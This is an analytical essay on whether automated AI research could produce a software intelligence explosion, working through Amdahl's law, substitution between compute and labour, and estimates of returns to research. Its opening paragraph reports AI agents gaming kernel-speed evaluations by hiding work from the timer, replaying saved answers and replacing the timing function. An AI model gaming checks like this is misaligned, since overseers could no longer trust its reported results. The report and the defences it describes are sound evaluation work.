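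A fast evaluation is also useless if a model can cheat on it. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their agents' kernel submissions for gaming the test. Some hid work where the timer didn't measure it, some saved an earlier answer and returned it, and some replaced the timing function. The researchers had to add defences against each trick, and people still reviewed any code before it became a new baseline.

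Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that agents will be good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of later training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. The kernel results fit Lambert's argument, since speed and correctness are unusually easy to score. But the argument is about the agents of early 2026, and better models may be able to balance more goals at once.

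### Replacing a component

Most of the limits above apply to a component's current design, so a lab can avoid them by replacing the component. For example, the bound on attention doesn't apply to a model that uses linear attention. No improvement to an LSTM's code could have matched the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was already tens of times as efficient at 2017 budgets. Code that uses 40% of a chip's peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better utilisation, but that limit doesn't apply to a new design that needs fewer operations.

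A faster kernel can run an existing model the same day, whereas a new architecture usually requires a new training run. The new architecture also starts with untuned code on chips designed for the old one. A method that needs half the operations but runs at a quarter of the utilisation takes twice as long. AI agents may reduce this disadvantage, since they can tune an unfamiliar kernel in days.

The table covers each component in its present form.

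| Component | Example of a past gain | Kind of limit | Remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for matrix multiplication | 23% on a Gemini kernel | Physical: peak speed of the chip | At most 2.5-fold at 40% utilisation, about 5-fold at 21% |
| Number of multiplications | 64 to 48 for 4-by-4 matrices | Proved: exponent of 9/4 | Large on paper, unknown in practice |
| Number formats | Up to 4-fold faster arithmetic, from 16 bits to 4 | Physical, with an unknown limit from accuracy | At most two more halvings |
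| Code for exact attention | 1.5- to 2-fold per chip generation | Physical: peak speed and exponentials | About 1.35-fold for the best 16-bit kernels |
| Number of comparisons in attention | 500-fold when attending to 2,000 of a million tokens | Conditional for guaranteed accuracy, unknown for ordinary text | Little with a guarantee, possibly large without |
| Optimizer | 1.1- to 2-fold over AdamW | Proved only for bowl-shaped problems, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
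| Text generation | 3.4 tokens per reading with speculative decoding | Physical: memory bandwidth | Depends on how few bytes per token a model needs |
| Reinforcement learning | Less idle time with asynchronous runs | Proved for pass-or-fail scores, otherwise unknown | Probably several-fold from engineering, unknown from better feedback |
| Search for an answer | 15.9% to 56% of software problems with 250 attempts | Proved for blind guessing, unknown for guided search | Large where a program can check partial answers |
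| Data preparation | 12-fold in small models, 2019–2025 | Unknown | Unknown, probably large |
| Evaluation | 5-fold fewer questions when both models answer the same ones | Proved: statistical error | Modest for detecting very small gains |

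## What happens if one component cannot be sped up?

A process takes as long as all its parts put together, so a part that stays slow eventually accounts for most of the total as the others get faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this basic point in a 1967 paper on how much faster many processors could be than one.

### Amdahl's law

If a process takes 100 hours and engineers make 95 hours of it run 100 times faster, that part takes 0.95 hours. The other five hours stay the same, so the whole process takes 5.95 hours, which is 16.8 times faster. Even if the 95 hours fell to zero, the other five would remain, so no improvement to that part can make the whole process more than 20 times faster.

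If components that take up a fraction *p* of the running time become *s* times faster, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. As *s* grows, this speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

If every part of a process can keep getting faster, the overall speedup has no fixed limit. Making every part ten times faster makes the whole process ten times faster, and doing so again makes it 100 times faster. But if 5% of the original running time cannot be reduced, the first tenfold speedup of the rest makes the whole process 6.9 times faster, the second raises that to 16.8, and the third to only 19.6.

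The law also helps identify which component to work on next. In the example, the unchanged part grows from 5% of the total time to 84% as the rest gets faster. Doubling its speed at the start would have cut the total from 100 hours to 97.5, while doubling it once the rest is fast cuts the total from 5.95 hours to 3.45. A lab therefore has little reason to work on a minor component until it becomes the bottleneck, and a component that has hardly improved so far may not have been worth working on yet.

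### Running a model and doing research

A component can be part of a running AI system, such as attention, or a step in the research that produces the next system, such as testing an idea. Amdahl's law applies to both, but the consequences differ.

A slow component limits how fast a particular model can run, but researchers can still look for a model that relies on it less.

A slow research step limits how quickly a lab can improve its models. Suppose each improvement takes 100 days: 10 to choose an idea, 30 to write the code, 30 for experiments, 20 for a training run and 10 for evaluation. If AI chose the ideas and wrote the code instantly, the lab would still need 60 days, and research would be only 1.7 times faster.

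Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe what happens if AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If the total computing needed is the sum of what each process needs, overall efficiency *A* follows the rule 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. When both start at 2, *A* is 1. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises *A* only to 1.98. Growth speeds up, then stalls unless AI starts improving the other process too. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in running models more efficiently, and smaller ones in designing new architectures.

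### More researchers, same computers

Amdahl's law assumes that each step involves a fixed amount of work. Real researchers can make trade-offs, for example by thinking harder about each experiment and running fewer of them. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, and *L* is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much computing power matters at the start, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

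If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, and the formula adds them up. If ρ is −1 and computing stays at 1, the formula becomes 1/(α + (1 − α)/*L*), which is Amdahl's law with α as the share of the work that is not sped up. For any ρ below zero, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can raise output.

For example, let ρ be −0.2, with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips. As research labour grows, *L*^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, which leaves *Y* = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32. Even unlimited research labour could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the pace of progress for other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

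| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 23.6 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

These limits apply to the pace of progress, which can still be very fast. At 32 times today's pace, a lab would make ten years of progress in under four months, although progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

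The limit also depends heavily on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of AI labs' research spending. If α is two-thirds instead of a half, the 32-fold limit falls to 7.6-fold.

Nobody has a reliable value of ρ for AI research, so sceptics have borrowed values from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit the speedup to less than sixfold. In the research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values imply limits between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

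### What the labs bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers, using data from AI labs. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that can easily substitute it for researchers will buy much more of it per researcher, while a lab that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures the strength of this response. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

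The study uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. It analyses the data in two ways.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, was 2.58 when computing was measured by the number of operations. This implies that a lab would use about six times as much computing per researcher if its relative price halved, so computing and labour look like good substitutes. The estimate was −0.10 when computing was measured by how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labs need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

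The results are opposite because a unit of computation got cheaper while a large experiment got more expensive. If chip time becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs ten times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. If the relevant price is that of a unit of computation, they were using more of something as it got cheaper, as they would with a substitute, but if it is the price of a large experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

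In an earlier version, *Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the second analysis if they had to, and that computing could be a major bottleneck. But the data are too weak to rely much on either analysis. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in 2024, and they applied it to every lab and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed.

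The figure itself is also doubtful. It implies that research took a quarter of the combined total, but a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues (2026), is that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Cunningham's colleagues on that paper include Whitfill and Wu, and it describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing are much of a guide to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. Factories also gained more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

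He also points out that estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies reorganise production to make better use of whatever is abundant. This can take decades in manufacturing, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in weeks.

Davidson's most important reply is that a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as software improves. If new software trains an equally capable model with half the computation, the lab can run twice as many experiments of that kind. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the latest models matter, and that these get larger as fast as software gets more efficient. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This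 is good evidence against the extreme view that research needs large experiments in fixed proportion to researchers, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

A less convincing reply is that unlimited AIs could work out the results of experiments by reasoning instead of running them. The AIs also run on chips, and doing a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning would take far more computation than running the network.

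Davidson thinks a maximum speedup below tenfold is implausible, because a lab could gain so much from running smaller experiments, using better designs and stopping failures early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would let an explosion get well under way before limited computing power slowed it much. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He presents these estimates as tentative judgements, informed by conversations with AI researchers.

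The formula's limit is also unreliable because setting both inputs to 1 with equal weights assumes that labs today are equally short of computing and labour. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, noted that computing for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were in balance at the start of that period and labour grew 1,000-fold, labour would now be the scarcer input. Even with ρ at −0.4, unlimited labour could then speed up progress about 100,000-fold instead of 5.7-fold. The higher figure is no more trustworthy than the lower one, because experiments have also come to need more computing, but the gap between them shows that the formula can establish little unless we know how scarce each input is now.

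### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that progress would be 25 times as fast once AI could do the job of the best human AI researcher, 250 times as fast with an AI vastly better than that, and 2,000 times as fast with full superintelligence.

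Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). In the discussion below the post, he imagined AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would go no faster, so progress could be at most 100 times as fast.

A commenter replied that an AI researcher like those in the scenario would think about 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it were only as good as people at those ten activities, it would finish them 30 times as fast, which would raise the limit to 3,000-fold. Once AI can do every activity at least as well as people, any remaining limit must come from something other than thinking, such as computing power.

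Newman largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to cover only the work of people with that job title, but in the scenario it meant an AI able to help with everything that goes into a better model. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but now thought such broad milestones could take longer to reach. In Tadepalli's model, too, tasks that only people can do limit research output, no matter how efficient AI becomes.

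The forecasters later moved in a similar direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because they expected smaller speedups before that point.

Another reply to Newman imagined a company with OpenAI's computers but only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. It would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. The commenter inferred that many fast, brilliant researchers could progress much faster. But the two effects need not be the same size. In the formula with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, cutting labour 100-fold makes progress 17 times slower, while multiplying it by 100 makes progress only six times faster.

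### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects some of the gains to be lost, and calls this "lossy self-improvement". Lambert thinks several kinds of friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

The agents' narrow focus on single scores is one source of friction. Another is that adding agents brings more repetition and less new work, a point for which Lambert cites Amdahl's law. People also decide which projects get computing power. Lambert doubts that a company would let agents freely use billions of dollars' worth of chips, so managers would remain a bottleneck even if the agents were excellent researchers.

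Lambert's earlier *State of play of AI progress* (2025) argued that speedups as large as those in *AI 2027* would require efficiency and coding to be the only bottlenecks, while real research depends on messy judgements about data. A commenter replied that the scenario's largest speedups come after AI has surpassed people at those judgements too. As with Newman, the disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the whole job.

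Later events have weakened part of Lambert's argument. In March 2026 he doubted that agents would make the novel discoveries needed for new kinds of AI, but within months AI systems were finding original ideas that settled famous problems in mathematics. This doesn't show that AI can invent a new training method, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, but a general lack of originality is no longer a good reason to think it can't. His point about managers is stronger, because a more capable model doesn't automatically get more authority. How much this limit on authority slows research depends on how willing companies are to delegate, and competition pushes them to delegate more.

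### Ways around a slow part

Amdahl's law takes the amount of work in each component as given. Researchers can change that amount, so the law doesn't imply that they must speed up every critical component of AI software.

A redesign can use the slow component less often. In the 100-hour example, running the five-hour step a tenth as often would cut its total time to half an hour. That would raise the limit on the overall speedup from 20-fold to 200-fold, and the actual speedup from 16.8-fold to 69-fold. This works when much of the slow work is repetitive or unnecessary, as when a language model stores earlier results instead of recomputing them. It stops working once every remaining use is necessary.

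Researchers can replace a component they cannot speed up, as they replaced the LSTM with the transformer. This works when another method can do the same job, but sometimes none can. For example, the only sure way to learn how a full-sized model behaves is to train one.

If the number of chips is fixed, running the slow part many times in parallel helps only if some chips were idle or the delay came from people. A lab with 100 times as many chips could run 100 independent experiments in the time of one. Without the extra chips, each experiment gets a hundredth of the existing ones, and the whole set takes as long as running them one after another.

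Even with unlimited chips, some steps have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem when one experiment depends on the result of another. A million AI researchers would also need ways to avoid duplicating one another's work.

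Trammell argues that better coordination tools can let more researchers work usefully at once. AI agents have an advantage because copies can share code and results without months of training. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI labour grows, the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once makes no difference. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they lag far enough behind, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Almost nobody has measured which of these is likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

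The most valuable way around slow experiments is probably to run them on smaller models. A test that uses a thousandth of the computation of a 90-day training run takes a little over two hours on the same chips, so a lab could try 1,000 ideas in the time one full run takes. Josephson points out in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that this works only if improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. Many do, but small tests can easily miss the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues found so important.

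### Training runs that take months

Training a new full-sized model is the hardest step to avoid. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months. Suppose a lab spends 12 months on research and then three months on training. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the cycle falls from 15 months to 3.12, a 4.8-fold speedup. The speedup can't exceed fivefold unless training gets shorter too.

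A training run is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. If a lab splits its chips between two runs, both take longer. The lab can continue its research while a model trains, but a discovery that requires retraining can't improve the AIs doing the research until a run that uses it has finished.

The lab can, however, use more efficient software to save time. If a new method needs half as much computation to train an equally capable model, the lab can finish in half the time instead of training a better model for the full three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, estimates how much retraining would slow progress. Without retraining, software efficiency might have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining would raise this to six,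 because the lab would use one doubling to halve the length of the run. Progress would still accelerate, but each doubling of its pace would take about 20% longer. The estimate assumes that halving the computation halves the training time, which is false if the series of updates can't be shortened.

Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, before the lab has shortened its training runs. Davidson simulated an explosion that starts when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In one mid-range case, the explosion takes five months without retraining, ten months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The simulation treats the explosion as over when the equations reach infinity, which no real system would, so only the comparison between these times is informative.

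A lab can improve an existing model by giving it better tools, running it with more efficient code or training it further on particular tasks, and these changes can take effect within days. They could keep research accelerating while the next model trains, but nobody knows how much they could help before the lab needed a new model. If these improvements run out early, training runs of about three months would make an explosion within a few weeks very unlikely, but would not prevent one that took a year or two.

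## How strong must the feedback be for software progress to accelerate?

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because new ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. An AI that took over all AI research would probably speed up progress a lot at first, because a lab could run many copies of it. Whether progress then kept accelerating on the same chips would depend on how much more research each further improvement needed.

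### Returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure the strength of this feedback by the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if doubling cumulative research effort makes AI software four times as efficient, *r* is 2.

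Their toy model shows why the size of *r* matters. A lab's chips can run one AI at the start, and each AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third needs 18, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the number of AIs keeps growing.

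If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers and takes 1.125 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite after eight months.

Progress is steady if each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, because the workforce has doubled too. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, so with twice the workforce it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 in the case where progress slows and 1.7 in the case where it accelerates.

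Economists usually write the same idea as an equation for the pace of progress, which Tadepalli also uses:

*dA*/*dt* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* equals λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, so *r* must be above 1. If β is 0.5, for instance, *r* is 2 when no work is duplicated, but falls to 1 if duplication reduces λ to 0.5.

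The threshold of 1 applies only when AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, making AI twice as efficient doesn't double the total research effort, so the feedback is weaker than *r* alone suggests.

### How far above the threshold

Progress can be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research and that *r* is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. They call this a "fizzle", but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year.

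However, an *r* just above 1 produces very little acceleration. The formula implies that efficiency has to double *r*/(*r* − 1) times before the pace of progress doubles. The table gives examples, assuming that *r* stays constant and no work is duplicated.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Efficiency gain needed for progress to become ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
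| 0.7 | 35% longer | Progress never gets that fast |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 100-billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1-million-fold |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | about 130-fold |
| 3 | 37% shorter | about 32-fold |

These gains matter because software can't improve forever on a fixed stock of chips. The chips can do only so many operations per second, and an AI researcher needs at least some operations to do any work, so its efficiency can't be infinite. *r* must therefore fall to zero as software approaches its physical limit.

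Such a limit affects the size of an explosion more than its timing. In the toy model's accelerating case, the first ten doublings take about 7.5 months, so a limit of about 1,000-fold would stop progress only two weeks before the eight-month mark. With an *r* of 1.2, progress would be little more than three times as fast as at the start when it reached the same limit.

Nobody knows where the limit to software progress is. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect it to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research. They expect developers to train that AI with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood, which suggests that training could become far more efficient. But estimates of how much computation a brain does are very uncertain, and whatever makes brains efficient may not work on chips.

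### Estimates by field

Researchers can estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months while the number of researchers doubles every 12 months. Efficiency then doubles 1.33 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, so *r* is about 1.3.

Computer chips show that *r* can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. The 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law is about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, which implies an *r* of about 5. Davidson had earlier estimated about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics processors used in AI, though he and Eth think these figures may be somewhat too high.

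For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published estimates for several fields in 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025) later estimated central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. The table includes the two that Tadepalli lists.

| Field | Estimate by | Central value of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 |
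| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The ranges are roughly 0.5 to 1.1 for chess, 0.8 to 2.4 for the earlier computer vision estimate, and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much less training data a program needs to learn Atari games, not how much less computation.

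Eth and Davidson also tried to estimate *r* for algorithms in general. They started from Sherry and Thompson's median improvement for the largest problems, 28% a year. The numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7% a year over several decades, so *r* would be about 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise treating this estimate with great caution. Most programmers don't design algorithms, and the result depends heavily on the size of the problem. The same method gives an *r* of about 2 for problems with a million items and slightly less than 1 for those with a thousand.

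### What the search problems show

Satisfiability, which is NP-complete, has the highest value of *r* in the table, while linear programming, a much easier problem in theory, is barely above the threshold. Worst-case difficulty is evidently a poor guide to how quickly research can improve performance on practical problems.

Chess fits the sceptics' argument better. Alpha-beta search already has the best possible rate of growth on some game trees, and the estimate for chess is the only one below 1. But chess is only one field, and the range for its estimate includes 1.

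Some of the spread probably comes from measurement. The choice of test problems and time limits can greatly change how fast solvers seem to improve, and researchers also have to decide whose work counts as effort in each field. The difference between 0.8 and 3.5 is therefore a poor measure of how much better the returns are in satisfiability.

None of these fields has the feedback loop. A better chess engine, for example, doesn't write chess engines. An *r* below 1 in chess would therefore slow AI research only if AI research depended on something with similarly poor returns. The size of the slowdown would depend on how the gains from different components combine.

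Some gains multiply, as when better data reduces the number of training steps a model needs and better code makes each step faster. If *r* is 0.6 for data and 0.6 for code, doubling the research on both improves efficiency by a factor of 2^0.6 × 2^0.6 = 2^1.2. The combined *r* is then 1.2, so the loop can accelerate even though neither component would pass the threshold alone. A component that has reached its limit adds no further gains, but it doesn't reduce the gains from the other. Where the components' running times add up instead, Amdahl's law applies, and the component with the lowest *r* eventually limits the overall speedup.

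### What changes when hardware is fixed

Eth and Davidson adjust the historical estimates for gains that most studies leave out. Better tools around a model and faster text generation multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double *r*. New abilities might raise it by about as much again. With these adjustments, their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4.

They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly. That growth let researchers run more experiments and look for improvements at untried scales, where easy discoveries were still available. On fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale. The lower end of the range applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if better prompts and tools can achieve a great deal. These are judgements rather than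 measurements, and the threshold is still well inside the range.

The definition of research effort also makes a big difference. Most estimates of *r* count only researchers, but labs also spend heavily on chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues recommend weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. They cite estimates that researchers account for about a third of the cost of developing a model and that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. The number of staff at leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If chips make up the other two-thirds of the cost, research effort has grown about threefold a year.

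With that figure, *r* is 0.8 if software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, 1.0 if it improves threefold, and 2.1 if it improves tenfold. All three rates are within the range of serious estimates.

If the number of chips is fixed, the strength of the feedback depends on whether more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If it does so in the same proportion, research effort can still grow as fast as efficiency. But if the experiments that matter need as much compute as before, only the researchers' input, which has a weight of one third, can grow. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise total effort by only about 26%, even if researchers and chips can replace each other as easily as in the ρ = 0 case of the constant-elasticity model. The feedback would be a third as strong, so *r* would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

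### Efficiency and automation together

AI is more likely to take over research gradually than all at once. In Tadepalli's model, a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips carry out many research tasks, all of which are necessary. Better software increases both the work each chip can do and the share of tasks AI can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both increase fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the lab can run more copies of its AI, but the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. For example, if people have to do 10% of the tasks, the model's central assumptions limit research output to about 370 times what the same people could produce without AI, however much AI labour is available. If only the share of automated tasks grows, the lab has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks, so even an AI that can do every task doesn't help much if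 the lab can run only a few copies.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns, both of which must exceed 1. The central estimate for efficiency is that it improved 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Research staff doubled about 1.24 times a year, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The estimate of returns for automation starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Most tasks are short and a few are very long, and the pattern in METR's tasks suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Each doubling of research effort would then shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. That would raise the limit people place on research output about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings,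 with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 doublings.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only automation was fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency was. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

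The central case also describes a very weak explosion. With returns of 1.07 and no duplicated work, efficiency has to double about 15 times, a 40,000-fold gain, before the pace of progress doubles. This meets Tadepalli's definition because progress does keep accelerating, but for a long time it would be hard to tell from steady exponential growth. If the efficiency returns were about 6% lower, progress would not accelerate at all.

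Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges the evidence on automation by comparing estimates based on METR's tasks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't change Tadepalli's result, which uses only the growth rate. But Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in practice grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. The automation returns would fall to 1 if task lengths doubled about every 15 months instead of every four, but four months of data from one company can't show that growth has slowed that much.

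A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. It also treats an AI's better-than-human research judgement as merely greater efficiency, so it could miss an explosion that came from better ideas. Tadepalli measured efficiency and staff growth over different periods, which matters when the ratio between them is so close to 1.

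### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback while people are still doing much of the research. They break it into three effects: that of better algorithms on an AI's ability, that of greater ability on research output, and that of extra research on algorithms, which is *r*. The strength of the loop is the product of all three, and progress accelerates without outside help if the product is above 1.

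They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate, based on how much AI speeds up engineers, that each point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

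Suppose, for illustration, that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds four points to the index and that *r* is 1.2. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, four points raise it by 41%, which eventually improves efficiency by another factor of 1.5. That is less than a second doubling, so the effect dies away. If each point instead raises productivity by 15%, four points raise it by 75%, and efficiency almost doubles again, which is about enough for the process to sustain itself.

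Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each point has been growing lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is much more pessimistic, concluding from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam credits the model to Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

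Disagreements like this arise easily because the model multiplies three effects, so someone who thinks each is half as large will find a loop that is an eighth as strong. Naam also cites data from OpenAI as evidence that the loop is weak. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing so too.

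Even if Naam is right about the present, his estimate is a poor guide to what would follow full automation. Research output responds weakly to better AI today partly because people still do much of the work and have to check the rest. As AI takes over more tasks, output should respond more strongly. Once AI does everything, doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour available, which is the situation *r* was designed for.

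### Speed and size

In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how large a software intelligence explosion would be if AI could do all AI research. They combined guesses about the initial jump in the pace of progress, the value of *r* and the distance to the limits of software. Their central value for *r* was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

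This kind of forecast is more useful than predicting whether efficiency goes to infinity in an equation. It accounts for the initial jump, which could bring several years of progress even if *r* is below 1, and for limits that could stop an explosion early even if *r* is high.

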